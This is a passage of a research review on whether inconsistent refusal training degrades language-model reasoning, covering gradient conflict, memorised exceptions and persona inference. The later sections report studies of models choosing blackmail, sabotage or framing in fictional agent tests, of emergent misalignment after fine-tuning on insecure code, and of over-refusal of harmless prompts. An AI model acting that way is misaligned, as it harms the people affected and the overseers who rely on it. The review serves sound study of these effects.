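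The reinforcement learning algorithm was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. These relative scores add up to zero, so any part of the gradient that all the answers share cancels out. Zhu and colleagues prove that, as a result, the dot product between two tasks' gradients can be no larger than the product of two numbers that measure how much the gradients vary within a group. For supervised training, the corresponding limit depends on the full length of the gradients. They measured this length at about 7.1 and the variation within a group at about 0.01.

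The proof limits the size of the dot product but does not determine its sign. Two tasks whose updates have a cosine near 1 move the weights in nearly the same direction, which would, to first order, help both tasks. Some of the damage from supervised training may have occurred because it moved the weights much farther.

Reinforcement learning also responds differently to contradictory labels. Suppose a grader rewards refusal on a fraction p of visits to a prompt and rewards answering on the rest. If the model refuses with probability q, its expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is linear in q. With p at 0.6, the best policy is therefore to refuse every time, not 60% of the time. Once the model does this, every response in a group gets the same score, and the prompt no longer produces a gradient. The persistent noise of supervised training can therefore disappear, but the model ends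 up following the majority label every time it sees the prompt.

But reinforcement learning does not always avoid conflict. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, rewarding correct answers, and on open-ended chat, using a learned reward model. The gradients for the two tasks often had a negative dot product. The Llama model's average chat score was −0.1 when it learned chat first and 31.0 when it learned mathematics first (one of the chat tests allows negative scores). The order mattered much less for Qwen, which had chat scores of 41.0 and 38.3.

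Cai and colleagues then applied projection separately within each module, such as a single attention block, whenever the gradients there conflicted. The average over all tests rose from 25.9 with plain mixing to 30.2 for Llama, and from 40.4 to 44.9 for Qwen. Chat scores rose by 9 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen. The mathematics average fell by 0.6 points for Llama and rose by 1.1 for Qwen, so the conflict had mainly been lowering chat scores.

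These results may be a better guide to refusal training than those of Zhu and colleagues, who used four tasks with answers that a program can check. Refusal training, like chat training, usually depends on a learned reward or a grader. In these results, the conflict hurt the less well-defined task most and mathematics hardly at all.

### Measurements of refusal gradients

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared gradients from refusal examples with gradients from a customer's training data, gradually replacing harmless data with examples in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. With only harmless data, the two gradients were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. The similarity fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, −0.09 at half and −0.16 when all of it was. The gradients conflicted because some examples contradicted the refusals, as the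 derivation above predicts.

One of the methods they tested, SafeInstr, amounts to training on contradictory signals. It adds a small set of refusals (here 100) to the customer's 1,000 examples, some of which comply with similar harmful requests. As the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%, unsafe answers to harmful questions rose from 3.1% to 37.5%, while accuracy on the harmless task, judging whether film reviews are positive, stayed between 93.8% and 94.5%. The damage to refusals did not spread to the other task, but the model was also being trained on that task, and classifying reviews requires far less reasoning than competition mathematics.

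*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for a user's task and for safety had a negative dot product in a large fraction of training steps. This is compatible with Yi and colleagues' average of 0.02, because two unrelated gradients would have a negative dot product about half the time. The effect on reasoning depends on whether the negative steps outweigh the positive ones over a whole run.

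Even a clear loss after fine-tuning doesn't have to come from conflict. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studied the opposite problem, in which harmless fine-tuning makes a model stop refusing. Models fine-tuned on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety still complied with more than 52% of harmful requests, though fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples did more damage. Conflict made the damage worse, but ordinary drift in the weights was enough to cause it.

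### Conflict between wordings of the same task

A rule that treats ibuprofen and paracetamol differently depends on a small difference in wording, so it matters where in the network such differences cause conflict. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained Llama models on several wordings of each task and computed a separate gradient for each wording. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the gradients for at least two wordings had opposite signs on 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients reduced their length by about a fifth.

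These figures suggest more conflict than there was. Five unrelated gradients would differ in sign on roughly 94% of the weights. The gradients for two wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, and the least similar pair had 0.29. A step on one wording therefore usually improved the others too, even though their gradients differed in sign on many weights.

The conflict was greatest in the first layers and declined with depth. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of weights with opposing signs was 23 percentage points higher in the first layer than in the last, and the cosine similarity was 0.27 lower. Sadrieh suggests that deeper layers represent a request more abstractly and depend less on its wording. Since mathematics questions pass through the same early layers, a refusal rule that depends on wording could in principle disturb them. But Sadrieh compared different wordings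 of tasks that the model should perform in the same way, and did not test refusal rules or measure whether the early-layer conflict harmed unrelated reasoning.

### Orthogonal projection as a remedy

If interference causes the alignment tax, removing the conflicting part of each refusal step should reduce it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, using Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. To represent general ability, they computed one gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 truthful ones. They then removed the part of each safety gradient that lay in the plane of these two. The remaining direction lowers the safety loss faster than any other direction that leaves the losses on the helpful and truthful examples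 unchanged to first order.

Unlike the projection in the two-weight example, this one removes all overlap, including overlap that would have helped. It also protects only what the reference examples cover, and only near the current weights. The researchers recomputed the reference gradients every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the training method. When they kept the initial gradients throughout supervised training, accuracy on SimpleQA was 1.0% instead of 3.6%.

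After supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, projection raised the reported average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. This measure averages the relative changes on ten tests, four of which measure safety, so a small absolute change on a very hard test can dominate it. For Qwen, about 7.5 points of that increase come from SimpleQA, where accuracy rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. Refusals can also lower a score on short factual questions, as DeepSeek found with R1.

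The other results for Qwen are mixed. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format and content, safety training lowered the score from 64.3 to 51.9, and projection restored it to 64.0. GPQA fell from 34.2 to 31.0 after safety training and recovered only to 31.3 with projection. MMLU fell from 73.5 to 72.1 and was even lower, at 70.6, with projection.

Gains in mathematics were small. After supervised safety training, projection raised Qwen's GSM8K score from 89.6 to 90.8 and its AIME 2024 score from 8.8 to 9.2. The AIME 2024 score rose to 11.0 when the researchers used 200 GSM8K problems as the reference instead, so the choice of reference seems to matter, as the theory predicts. But they give no mathematics scores from before safety training, so it is unclear how much lost performance there was to recover. They describe interference as one of several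 sources of the alignment tax.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) adapts the idea to reinforcement learning. If W is a layer's weight matrix and the columns of K are that layer's inputs on general reasoning text, the goal is a change Δ to W for which ΔK = 0. Then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer's output on that text stays the same.

Projection can also help when refusal examples conflict with similar harmless ones, which is much closer to the case of inconsistent rules. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways to reduce over-refusal. Halving the weight of the harmful examples reduced it but also lowered a safety score from 0.96 to 0.86. Removing a few refusal-related directions from the gradient reduced over-refusal about as well and kept the safety score at 0.95. A developer may therefore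 be able to resolve a conflict at the boundary of a refusal rule without giving up the rule.

### Two kinds of refusal in two orders

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, taught models two reasons to refuse. Under the knowledge rule, a model should decline when it can't know the answer, such as when someone asks for a fictional person's phone number. Under the safety rule, it should decline to give out a real person's private number. The safety data also taught the models to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. They trained three models on each dataset alone, on one dataset after the other in both orders, and on the two mixed together. The last three columns give the percentage of harmless test prompts that each model refused.

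| Training | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, Qwen | GSM8K, Gemma | Refused, Llama | Refused, Qwen | Refused, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 62.6 | 47.6 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 82.8 |
| Knowledge only | 42.3 | 37.5 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| Safety only | 50.3 | 71.1 | 50.9 | 12.4 | 20.4 | 79.6 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 66.6 | 70.1 | 51.8 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 32.4 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 35.3 | 60.2 | 45.3 | 74.8 | 65.8 | 84.2 |
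| Mixed | 52.3 | 61.6 | 46.3 | 16.0 | 22.4 | 35.8 |

The same two datasets had very different effects depending on their order. When the safety data came first, Llama lost 30 points on GSM8K, while Qwen and Gemma lost two or three. MMLU scores fell by 16 points for Llama, 8 for Qwen and 11 for Gemma. When the knowledge data came first, all three models scored higher on GSM8K than before any refusal training, and none lost more than two points on MMLU.

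Much of the loss may come from the model refusing to answer. After safety-first training, Llama refused three quarters of harmless prompts and half the questions on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. Its accuracy on the TriviaQA questions it did attempt rose from 76% to 84%, though those may have been the easier ones. If it also refused about 46% of the GSM8K problems, that alone would explain the lower score. Son and colleagues do not report refusals on GSM8K, but they too suspect that safety-first training suppresses responses in general.

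Qwen's scores support the same conclusion. Knowledge training alone cut its GSM8K score from 62.6 to 37.5, and further training on the safety data raised it to 70.1. Probably either the examples of harmless requests with answers led the model to attempt the problems again, or the reasoning in those examples improved how it wrote out its steps. A second round of refusal training is unlikely to have retaught arithmetic to a model that had lost it.

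Son and colleagues also measured how a model's internal activity differed between a request it refused and a closely matched one it answered. In the layer where knowledge and safety refusals were most alike, the differences for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. Training on one refusal rule is therefore likely to affect another. But the knowledge and safety rules each have a good reason and don't contradict each other, so this experiment shows the effect of combining rules, not of inconsistency.

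### From conflicting tasks to inconsistent rules

Inconsistent refusal rules can reduce reasoning ability through interference only if refusal gradients oppose reasoning gradients, inconsistent labels strengthen that opposition, and the damage persists despite any training on reasoning. The studies above support parts of this account in different settings.

The evidence for the first condition is limited. Yi and colleagues found almost no relation between refusals and a harmless task, and projection recovered little performance in mathematics. The losses Zhu and colleagues measured show that narrow supervised training can seriously harm other skills, but each of their tasks had consistent answers. By analogy, a developer who trains only on refusals in the final stage could see similar losses, whether or not the refusals make sense.

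The second condition has the least support. Contradictory labels produce gradients that oppose each other, and Yi and colleagues' measurements confirm that refusals conflict with examples of compliance. But none of these studies compared the reasoning gradient with gradients from consistent and inconsistent versions of the same refusal data. For now, the claim that contradictory refusal labels also conflict with reasoning tasks such as algebra rests only on an analogy with multi-task training.

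The analogy is closest for models that learn to reason about refusals before they answer. In the derivation above, the contradiction affected only the choice between refusing and answering. If the training data instead contain long chains of thought that reach opposite verdicts from the same facts, the conflict extends to the intermediate steps, and the model may use similar steps in mathematics. A rule-principle conflict could also have this effect if some examples apply the principle and others explain it away. Whether the third condition holds would then depend on how much sound reasoning the rest of the training contains. Zhu and colleagues' mixed training suggests that enough practice on other tasks can prevent a loss, though they did not mix in any examples of bad reasoning.

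## The view that models store odd rules as exceptions

On the third view, a large model learns a refusal rule about ibuprofen as a special case, and its algebra doesn't change. In this kind of learning, called compartmentalization, the new behaviour appears only in the cases that training covered. English speakers learn irregular verbs in much the same way. They say "went" rather than "goed", but they still add "-ed" to most verbs to form the past tense, as in "jumped".

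The view that models store odd rules as exceptions is hard to take for granted, because the same weights would have to hold both a general method and the cases that break it. The best explanation so far of how they could do this comes from small networks trained on data containing wrong answers.

### Networks that memorize wrong answers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on two tasks. The first was to add two numbers between 1000 and 4999. The researchers replaced 2%, 5% or 10% of the answers in 40,000 training sums with random numbers in which every digit was wrong, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. The second was to answer questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" This required combining two facts from the training text, that Drew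 is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. Here, 5% or 10% of the 6,400 training answers named a random person.

The wrong labels are random, so a network can reproduce them only by memorizing them. The addition network first learned to add. By about step 4,000 of training, it correctly answered nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. After step 5,000, it began to give the wrong labels instead. By the end, it reproduced nearly all of them and still solved nearly all the new sums in a separate test set. The network for the two-step questions went through similar stages, though it never answered all the mislabelled questions correctly.

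The trained network might recognise a memorised sum and skip the addition, or it might do the addition and then replace the result. Du and colleagues tested this with the logit lens, a technique that converts the activity after an intermediate layer directly into an answer, skipping the later layers. They looked only at the first digit of the answer. For the mislabelled sums, the activity just before the final layer gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. After the final layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The network had therefore often computed the correct digit and then overridden it.

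For the two-step questions, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read the answer from the network's activity. It identified the correct person for just over 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% by guessing.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Du and colleagues also intervened. They removed the information about the person in the middle, such as Drew, from the network's activity. This made the memorized answers much less likely, though the effect was smaller than on new questions. A network that had simply linked each question to its memorized answer would not have needed that information, so the exceptions evidently depended on the reasoning steps.

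In the addition network, the researchers could see how single neurons stored an exception. One neuron was strongly active for sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. The network had memorized 6,108 as the answer to 3,536 + 4,028, though the correct answer is 7,564. For that sum, the neuron's activity fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards, while its overall pattern became only a little noisier. When the researchers restored the earlier activity, the network gave many fewer of the wrong answers it had memorized, and its accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

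This is the strongest case for the third view. The network kept the skill that the test measures, even though the wrong sums contradict it. A refusal rule about ibuprofen doesn't contradict anything in algebra, so a large model should be able to store the rule even more easily without harming its reasoning.

Du and colleagues deliberately kept the share of wrong answers low, however, and they expect generalization to collapse eventually as that share rises. With 10% wrong answers, a four-layer network answered only 68% of new two-step questions correctly, so they used eight layers for their main results. They saw the same override in a network with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, but they trained all their networks, including this one, from scratch, and none wrote out its reasoning.

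### How much room exceptions need

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked out mathematically when a learner can both memorize random labels and apply a rule to new examples. In their model, each training example is a list x of d random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows the rule, which is the sign of w⋆ · x, where w⋆ is a fixed list of weights hidden from the learner. With probability ε, the label is random, and they call it a "fact". The training data doesn't mark which labels are facts and which follow the rule.

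A linear model can't both learn the rule and fit the random labels, because it has only a single list of weights. If it learned w⋆ exactly, it would get half of the random labels wrong, and any change that fits them better would move it away from the rule.

Kernel methods have more room. They predict a label by comparing the new input with every training example. The comparison can take the form

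K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ measures how similar two inputs are. It equals 1 when they are identical and is close to 0, about 1/√d, when they are two different random inputs. For different inputs ρ² is therefore negligible, and the second term matters only when the model meets an example it has already seen. The first term lets the model learn the rule from all the examples together, and the second lets it store individual exceptions.

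With a squared-error loss and almost no penalty on large weights, the model recalls every fact as long as μ⋆ is above zero. But if μ⋆ is too large, it learns the rule less well. It achieves perfect recall and the best generalization available to this kind of model together only when

μ⋆²/μ₁² = π/[2(1 − ε)²] − 1

This ratio is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random, 1.45 when 20% are, and 5.28 when 50% are. The more exceptions there are, the more of its capacity the model must use to store them. With the hinge loss, another common loss, the two optima are close but not identical.

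Even at the ideal ratio, exceptions slow the learning of the rule. Farné and colleagues derive the error on new examples when data are plentiful:

error ≈ √(π − 2(1 − ε)²) / [√2 π (1 − ε) √α]

Here α is the number of training examples divided by d. According to this formula, making a tenth of the labels random raises the error by about 28%, and the learner would need about 65% more examples to make up for it. Deleting a tenth of the examples would raise the error by only about 5%, so most of the harm comes from the misleading labels. But this harm is to the rule that the exceptions break, and the model contains no second, unrelated rule that could represent algebra.

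The researchers also tested image networks, which learn their own features. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels, out of 6,144 training images. When the features were random and fixed, the version that did best on new cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. In a four-layer network with learned features, the best version got every car label right. Cars form a recognisable category, as questions about ibuprofen do, so this experiment is the closer parallel to a refusal rule. But all the networks in the main comparison trained on the car labels, so it doesn't show whether leaving out the cars would have improved their performance on cats and dogs.

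### Removing political censorship from DeepSeek-R1

Political censorship in Chinese models is a full-scale test of this view. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, paired questions about events sensitive in China with matching questions about Western events, such as the Tiananmen Square killings with the Kent State shootings. For 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question sensitive in China but not the Western one. The rule follows a political line, so it is less arbitrary than one that separates ibuprofen from paracetamol, but it is still a rule-principle conflict because it goes against the general principle of answering factual questions.

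In 2025 the search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to remove this censorship and released the result as R1-1776. It did the same with a smaller 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from R1's outputs. *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* reports the smaller model's scores before and after this fine-tuning. The censorship score measures how often a model evades a question or sanitises its answer, as judged by people and language models on more than 1,000 questions. DROP tests reading and simple arithmetic on short passages.

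| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | 80.53 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 70 | 70 |
| MATH-500 | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| GPQA | 65.2 | 65.05 |
| MMLU | 88.52 | 88.40 |
| DROP | 84.55 | 84.83 |

Perplexity's *R1 1776*, which describes the full 671-billion-parameter model, likewise reports "no impact on its core reasoning capabilities". If the censorship rule had been impairing the model's reasoning, removing it should have raised the scores, and it did not. The largest change on any of the reasoning tests was 0.3 points, which is between one and two problems on MATH-500. But Perplexity measured the "before" scores itself only for MMLU and DROP and took the others from DeepSeek's paper, so small differences in testing could hide a small change.

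The comparison can't show that learning the rule did no harm to the model's reasoning. If learning to censor had damaged weights that the model uses for mathematics, training it to discuss Tiananmen Square would not repair them, and its scores would be equally low before and after that training. Testing for such damage would require a copy of the model that had never learned the rule.

It is also unclear how much of a rule the smaller model had to begin with. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked the same 70-billion-parameter model 10,030 questions that the full R1 censors. It refused or gave stock answers to only 0.15% of them. Perplexity used different questions and also counted evasive or sanitised answers. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. In one family of models that Frank studied, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations while slanted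 answers increased.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found refusals on sensitive Chinese topics in the 70-billion-parameter model and, after quantization, in its uncensored successor. Companies often quantize a model before they deploy it, which means rounding its weights so that each takes up fewer bits. The uncensored model refused none of ten groups of topics at 16 bits per weight, but all ten after rounding to 8 bits. Perplexity had been serving a quantized version to its customers, and fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

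In an online discussion, *The "uncensored" Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a participant suggested that fine-tuning had moved the weights by less than the gap between neighboring rounded values. If a weight moves by a tenth of that gap, it will round to the same value as before about nine times in ten. Nobody in the discussion had checked this against the weights.

Whatever the exact cause, the original rule survived the fine-tuning that concealed it. R1-1776 therefore still contains the rule, and any loss in performance from storing it would appear in both columns of the table. The result also fits the third view, because a change to the weights small enough for rounding to undo switched off the censorship while the mathematics scores stayed the same.

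### Adding a censorship rule

Naseh and colleagues ran the reverse experiment and included the control that Perplexity's comparison lacks. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 worked reasoning examples and added up to 30 examples of censored answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan.

| Censored examples added | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 |
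|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 41.9 | 84.6 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 41.9 | 81.0 |
| 5 | 23.0 | 46.0 | 82.2 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 44.9 | 81.0 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 43.0 | 82.8 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 43.4 | 81.2 |

The average of the three tests is almost the same with 30 censored examples as with none. MATH-500 is lower in every version with censored examples, which could mean the rule does slight harm. But the score fell by 3.6 points with a single example and no further with 30, which looks more like chance variation between training runs. Every version trained on the same 1,000 reasoning examples, so extra practice can't explain why the scores held up. That reasoning training might still have protected the model in a way that training on refusals alone would not.

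But as the researchers added examples, the model also censored more questions on other sensitive topics and answered more biology, chemistry and physics questions without first writing out any reasoning. The censored examples all lacked reasoning, so the model may have learned to skip it too. Naseh and colleagues point out that an answer without reasoning isn't necessarily wrong, but a model that skips this step is likely to do worse on hard problems.

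### Where refusal sits inside a model

If refusal depends on a small part of a network, a developer could add an odd rule by changing little else. Several studies have looked for that part. Each layer of a transformer has an attention component, which moves information between words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at each word. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied one component at a time from models trained to refuse into matching models without that training. They tested the resulting models on harmful requests that the model with refusal training had refused and the other had answered. In one pair of models, copying all the MLP weights produced 17 to 27 refusals out of 30, depending on the test set, while copying the attention weights produced 2 to 10.

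This is localization only in a loose sense, since MLPs hold most of the weights in these models. In six separate searches for the most useful group of four layers, Zong and colleagues picked layers 8 to 11 first every time. But in five of the six searches, copying a further group sometimes reduced the number of refusals instead of adding to them. In the pair described above, copying the full set of MLP weights also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests.

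Searches for individual neurons have found even smaller parts of models that affect refusals, but these parts have less control over them. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) identified between 48 and 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total, in models that handle both text and images. Disabling them reduced refusals by only 9% to 33%, and some of the models mainly lost the stock wording. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found something similar for about 50 neurons that control a standard refusal phrase. With those neurons disabled, the model still warned of harm in other words, and it continued to do so with 500 neurons disabled.

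A decision to refuse may start in one small part of a model and then spread. In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank traced political censorship and the refusal of harmful requests in three models. In each model, a component in a middle layer acted as a trigger, and many later components strengthened the signal. Disabling the trigger weakened most of the later components tested.

Different kinds of refusal also share internal mechanisms, as Son and colleagues found for knowledge and safety refusals. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the internal patterns behind 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to incomplete questions. The patterns typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. They shared a core set of features, while other features were specific to a topic or a style of refusing. So a model that already refuses some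 requests might need only a new trigger to refuse questions about ibuprofen. But when the researchers strengthened any one of the 11 patterns, the model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

None of this establishes that refusal is separate from reasoning or knowledge, and how separate it is seems to vary between models. In a study of censorship, Frank suppressed the internal pattern for politically sensitive topics in four models. Three then gave accurate answers, but the fourth described the wrong historical events in 72% of its answers. Frank concludes that this model's factual knowledge was entangled with the censorship.

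### From wrong sums to rules of conduct

A refusal rule is broader than a wrong sum, which weakens the analogy. Each exception in the small networks was a single input with a single answer, so the network only had to recognise that input. A refusal rule covers countless wordings, so the model must also learn which requests the rule covers. Some fine-tuned behaviours appear only with a particular cue, but researchers have also reported that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions a topic that is sensitive in China.

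The analogy fits an arbitrary rule much better than contradictory labels. The addition task has 16 million possible sums and its training set has only 40,000, which means few sums appeared twice and almost none had two different answers. With contradictory labels, the same question about ibuprofen may be refused in one example and answered in another, so the model has no single exception to store.

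Publicly available safety data may also contain more errors than the data in these experiments. Song and colleagues reported that 14.9% of records in a random sample of HH-RLHF were flawed, a higher rate than any that Du and colleagues tested. The two figures are not directly comparable, because errors in refusal labels leave the mathematics examples correct. On the third view, a high error rate should ruin the model's ability to judge what to refuse well before it affects algebra.

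This view is harder to apply to models that write out their reasoning. The addition network overrode its answer in its last layer, without any visible reasoning, but a reasoning model has to either deal with the exception in its chain of thought or skip that stage. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 usually skips it. In a balanced set of 300 responses, 96% of the refusals had an empty chain of thought. An exception that bypasses the reasoning is unlikely to corrupt it, but a developer who trains a model to argue its way to each refusal loses that protection.

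Finally, a wrong sum such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 contains no information about how to behave, so learning it need not change a network's other answers. But a model that learns to withhold a painkiller's dose from an adult may also learn something about what kind of assistant it should be.

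## The view that models infer a character from the rules they are taught

Anthropic trains its Claude models on the assumption that teaching a narrow behavior can affect how a model behaves more broadly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and conduct the company wants its models to have, gives the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in the unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person. A model trained to follow this rule might come to see itself as an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person" it is talking to. It could then put protecting itself first in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

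Askell and colleagues therefore rely mostly on the model's judgement and try to explain the rules they keep. They grant that rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and they keep a few absolute prohibitions. They also expect their document to be unclear or even contradictory in places, and want the model to follow its spirit there. If they are right about how rules generalize, an unexplained contradiction is risky because the model has to supply its own explanation.

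### The argument step by step

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a theory that would explain this. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many kinds of character, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this theory, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such an inference could work. Suppose a considerate character declines to give a painkiller's usual dose 1% of the time, and a self-protective one declines 20% of the time. A third character is considerate except that it always refuses for ibuprofen and always answers for paracetamol. Before training, the model gives these characters probabilities of about 99%, 1% and 0.01%. It is then trained on pairs of examples, each with a refusal for ibuprofen and an answer for paracetamol. The three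 characters would produce such a pair with probabilities 0.0099, 0.16 and 1. After each pair, Bayes' rule multiplies each character's current probability by its probability of producing that pair, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Pairs seen | Considerate | Self-protective | Considerate with an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| 2 | 21% | 57% | 22% |
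| 3 | 1% | 29% | 70% |
| 5 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Self-protection is the best explanation after two pairs, but the exception overtakes it from the third pair on because it fits the data better, even though it seemed far less likely at the start. Real training doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation suggests that a model could infer a bad character from a few examples and store an exception once it has seen many. Without the paracetamol answers, a character who refuses every question about medicines would fit just as well.

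For inconsistent refusal rules to weaken reasoning by this route, four claims have to be true.

1. Training on a narrow behaviour changes what a model does in unrelated situations. Many teams have tested this and found such changes, though their extent varies a great deal.
2. The change depends on what the behaviour implies about the Assistant, so the same behaviour has a different effect when it comes with a good reason. Anthropic has tested this for conduct in ethical dilemmas.
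3. An arbitrary or contradictory refusal rule implies a careless, self-protective or erratic character. This is untested.
4. A model that takes on such a character reasons less well. Researchers have measured ability after other changes of character, with mixed results.

### The same action with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested the second claim, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4. They placed the model in fictional situations where it acted as an autonomous agent and could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Averaged over the three tests, the model took the harmful option 22% of the time.

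The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to do wrong in situations much like the test. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, and deleted the instructions before training. In these transcripts, the assistant still declined every time, but it more often explained its choice in terms of its values. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

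In another dataset, which looked much less like the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice rather than acting. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice improved the model's conduct as much as 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions. Much depended on how the advice was written. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

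These results support the second claim, since the assistant's action stayed the same while its stated reasons changed. But the rewritten answers may also have been better in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain several of their findings. They measured only conduct and report no scores for mathematics, science or code. In training, the assistant refused to take a harmful action itself, which is quite different from refusing to answer a user's question about a painkiller. They also didn't train a version on inconsistent behaviour.

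What models learn about character doesn't always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about badly behaved AI systems. The model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after it learned to reason step by step. The effect also didn't extend to more realistic tests of chat and agents. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived reinforcement learning. The two teams used different models and documents, and neither has isolated what makes the effects last.

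### Emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence for the first claim comes from emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash.

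Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, rewards for gaming a task's score, and unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The last case is the most relevant to arbitrary refusal rules because that taste is odd but harmless.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) examines why a model becomes bad in general when a narrower change would also fit its training data. It compares the weight changes that make a model misbehave everywhere with those that make it misbehave only in the trained domain. The general changes reached a lower training loss and were more robust to perturbation. They also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that the model already had a well-developed concept of bad behaviour that fine-tuning could draw on.

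The lower loss might come from not having to classify questions. A model that gives bad advice only on medical questions must first recognise them. If it assigns a 95% probability to a question about protein powder being medical, it gives the bad answer a probability of about 0.95, for a loss of −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. A model that gives bad advice about everything doesn't need to make this distinction, so its loss can approach zero. The training data contains no good answers to non-medical questions, so training doesn't penalise this simpler policy.

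Soligo and colleagues obtained the narrow solution by penalising changes elsewhere. In outline, training then minimises

loss on the bad advice + λ × KL(original model, new model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the new model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original's on prompts outside the domain. It is zero if they haven't moved, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model can therefore learn a narrow vice, but ordinary fine-tuning on that vice alone tends to produce the general one.

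Refusal training often includes a partial substitute for this penalty. If the data also contain answers to questions about paracetamol and to thousands of ordinary requests, a model that starts refusing or misbehaving everywhere will have a high loss on those examples. An arbitrary rule in a mixed dataset should therefore generalize less than insecure code does when it makes up the whole dataset. A developer who trains on refusals alone, as Huang and colleagues did, doesn't get this protection.

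### How far the new character extends

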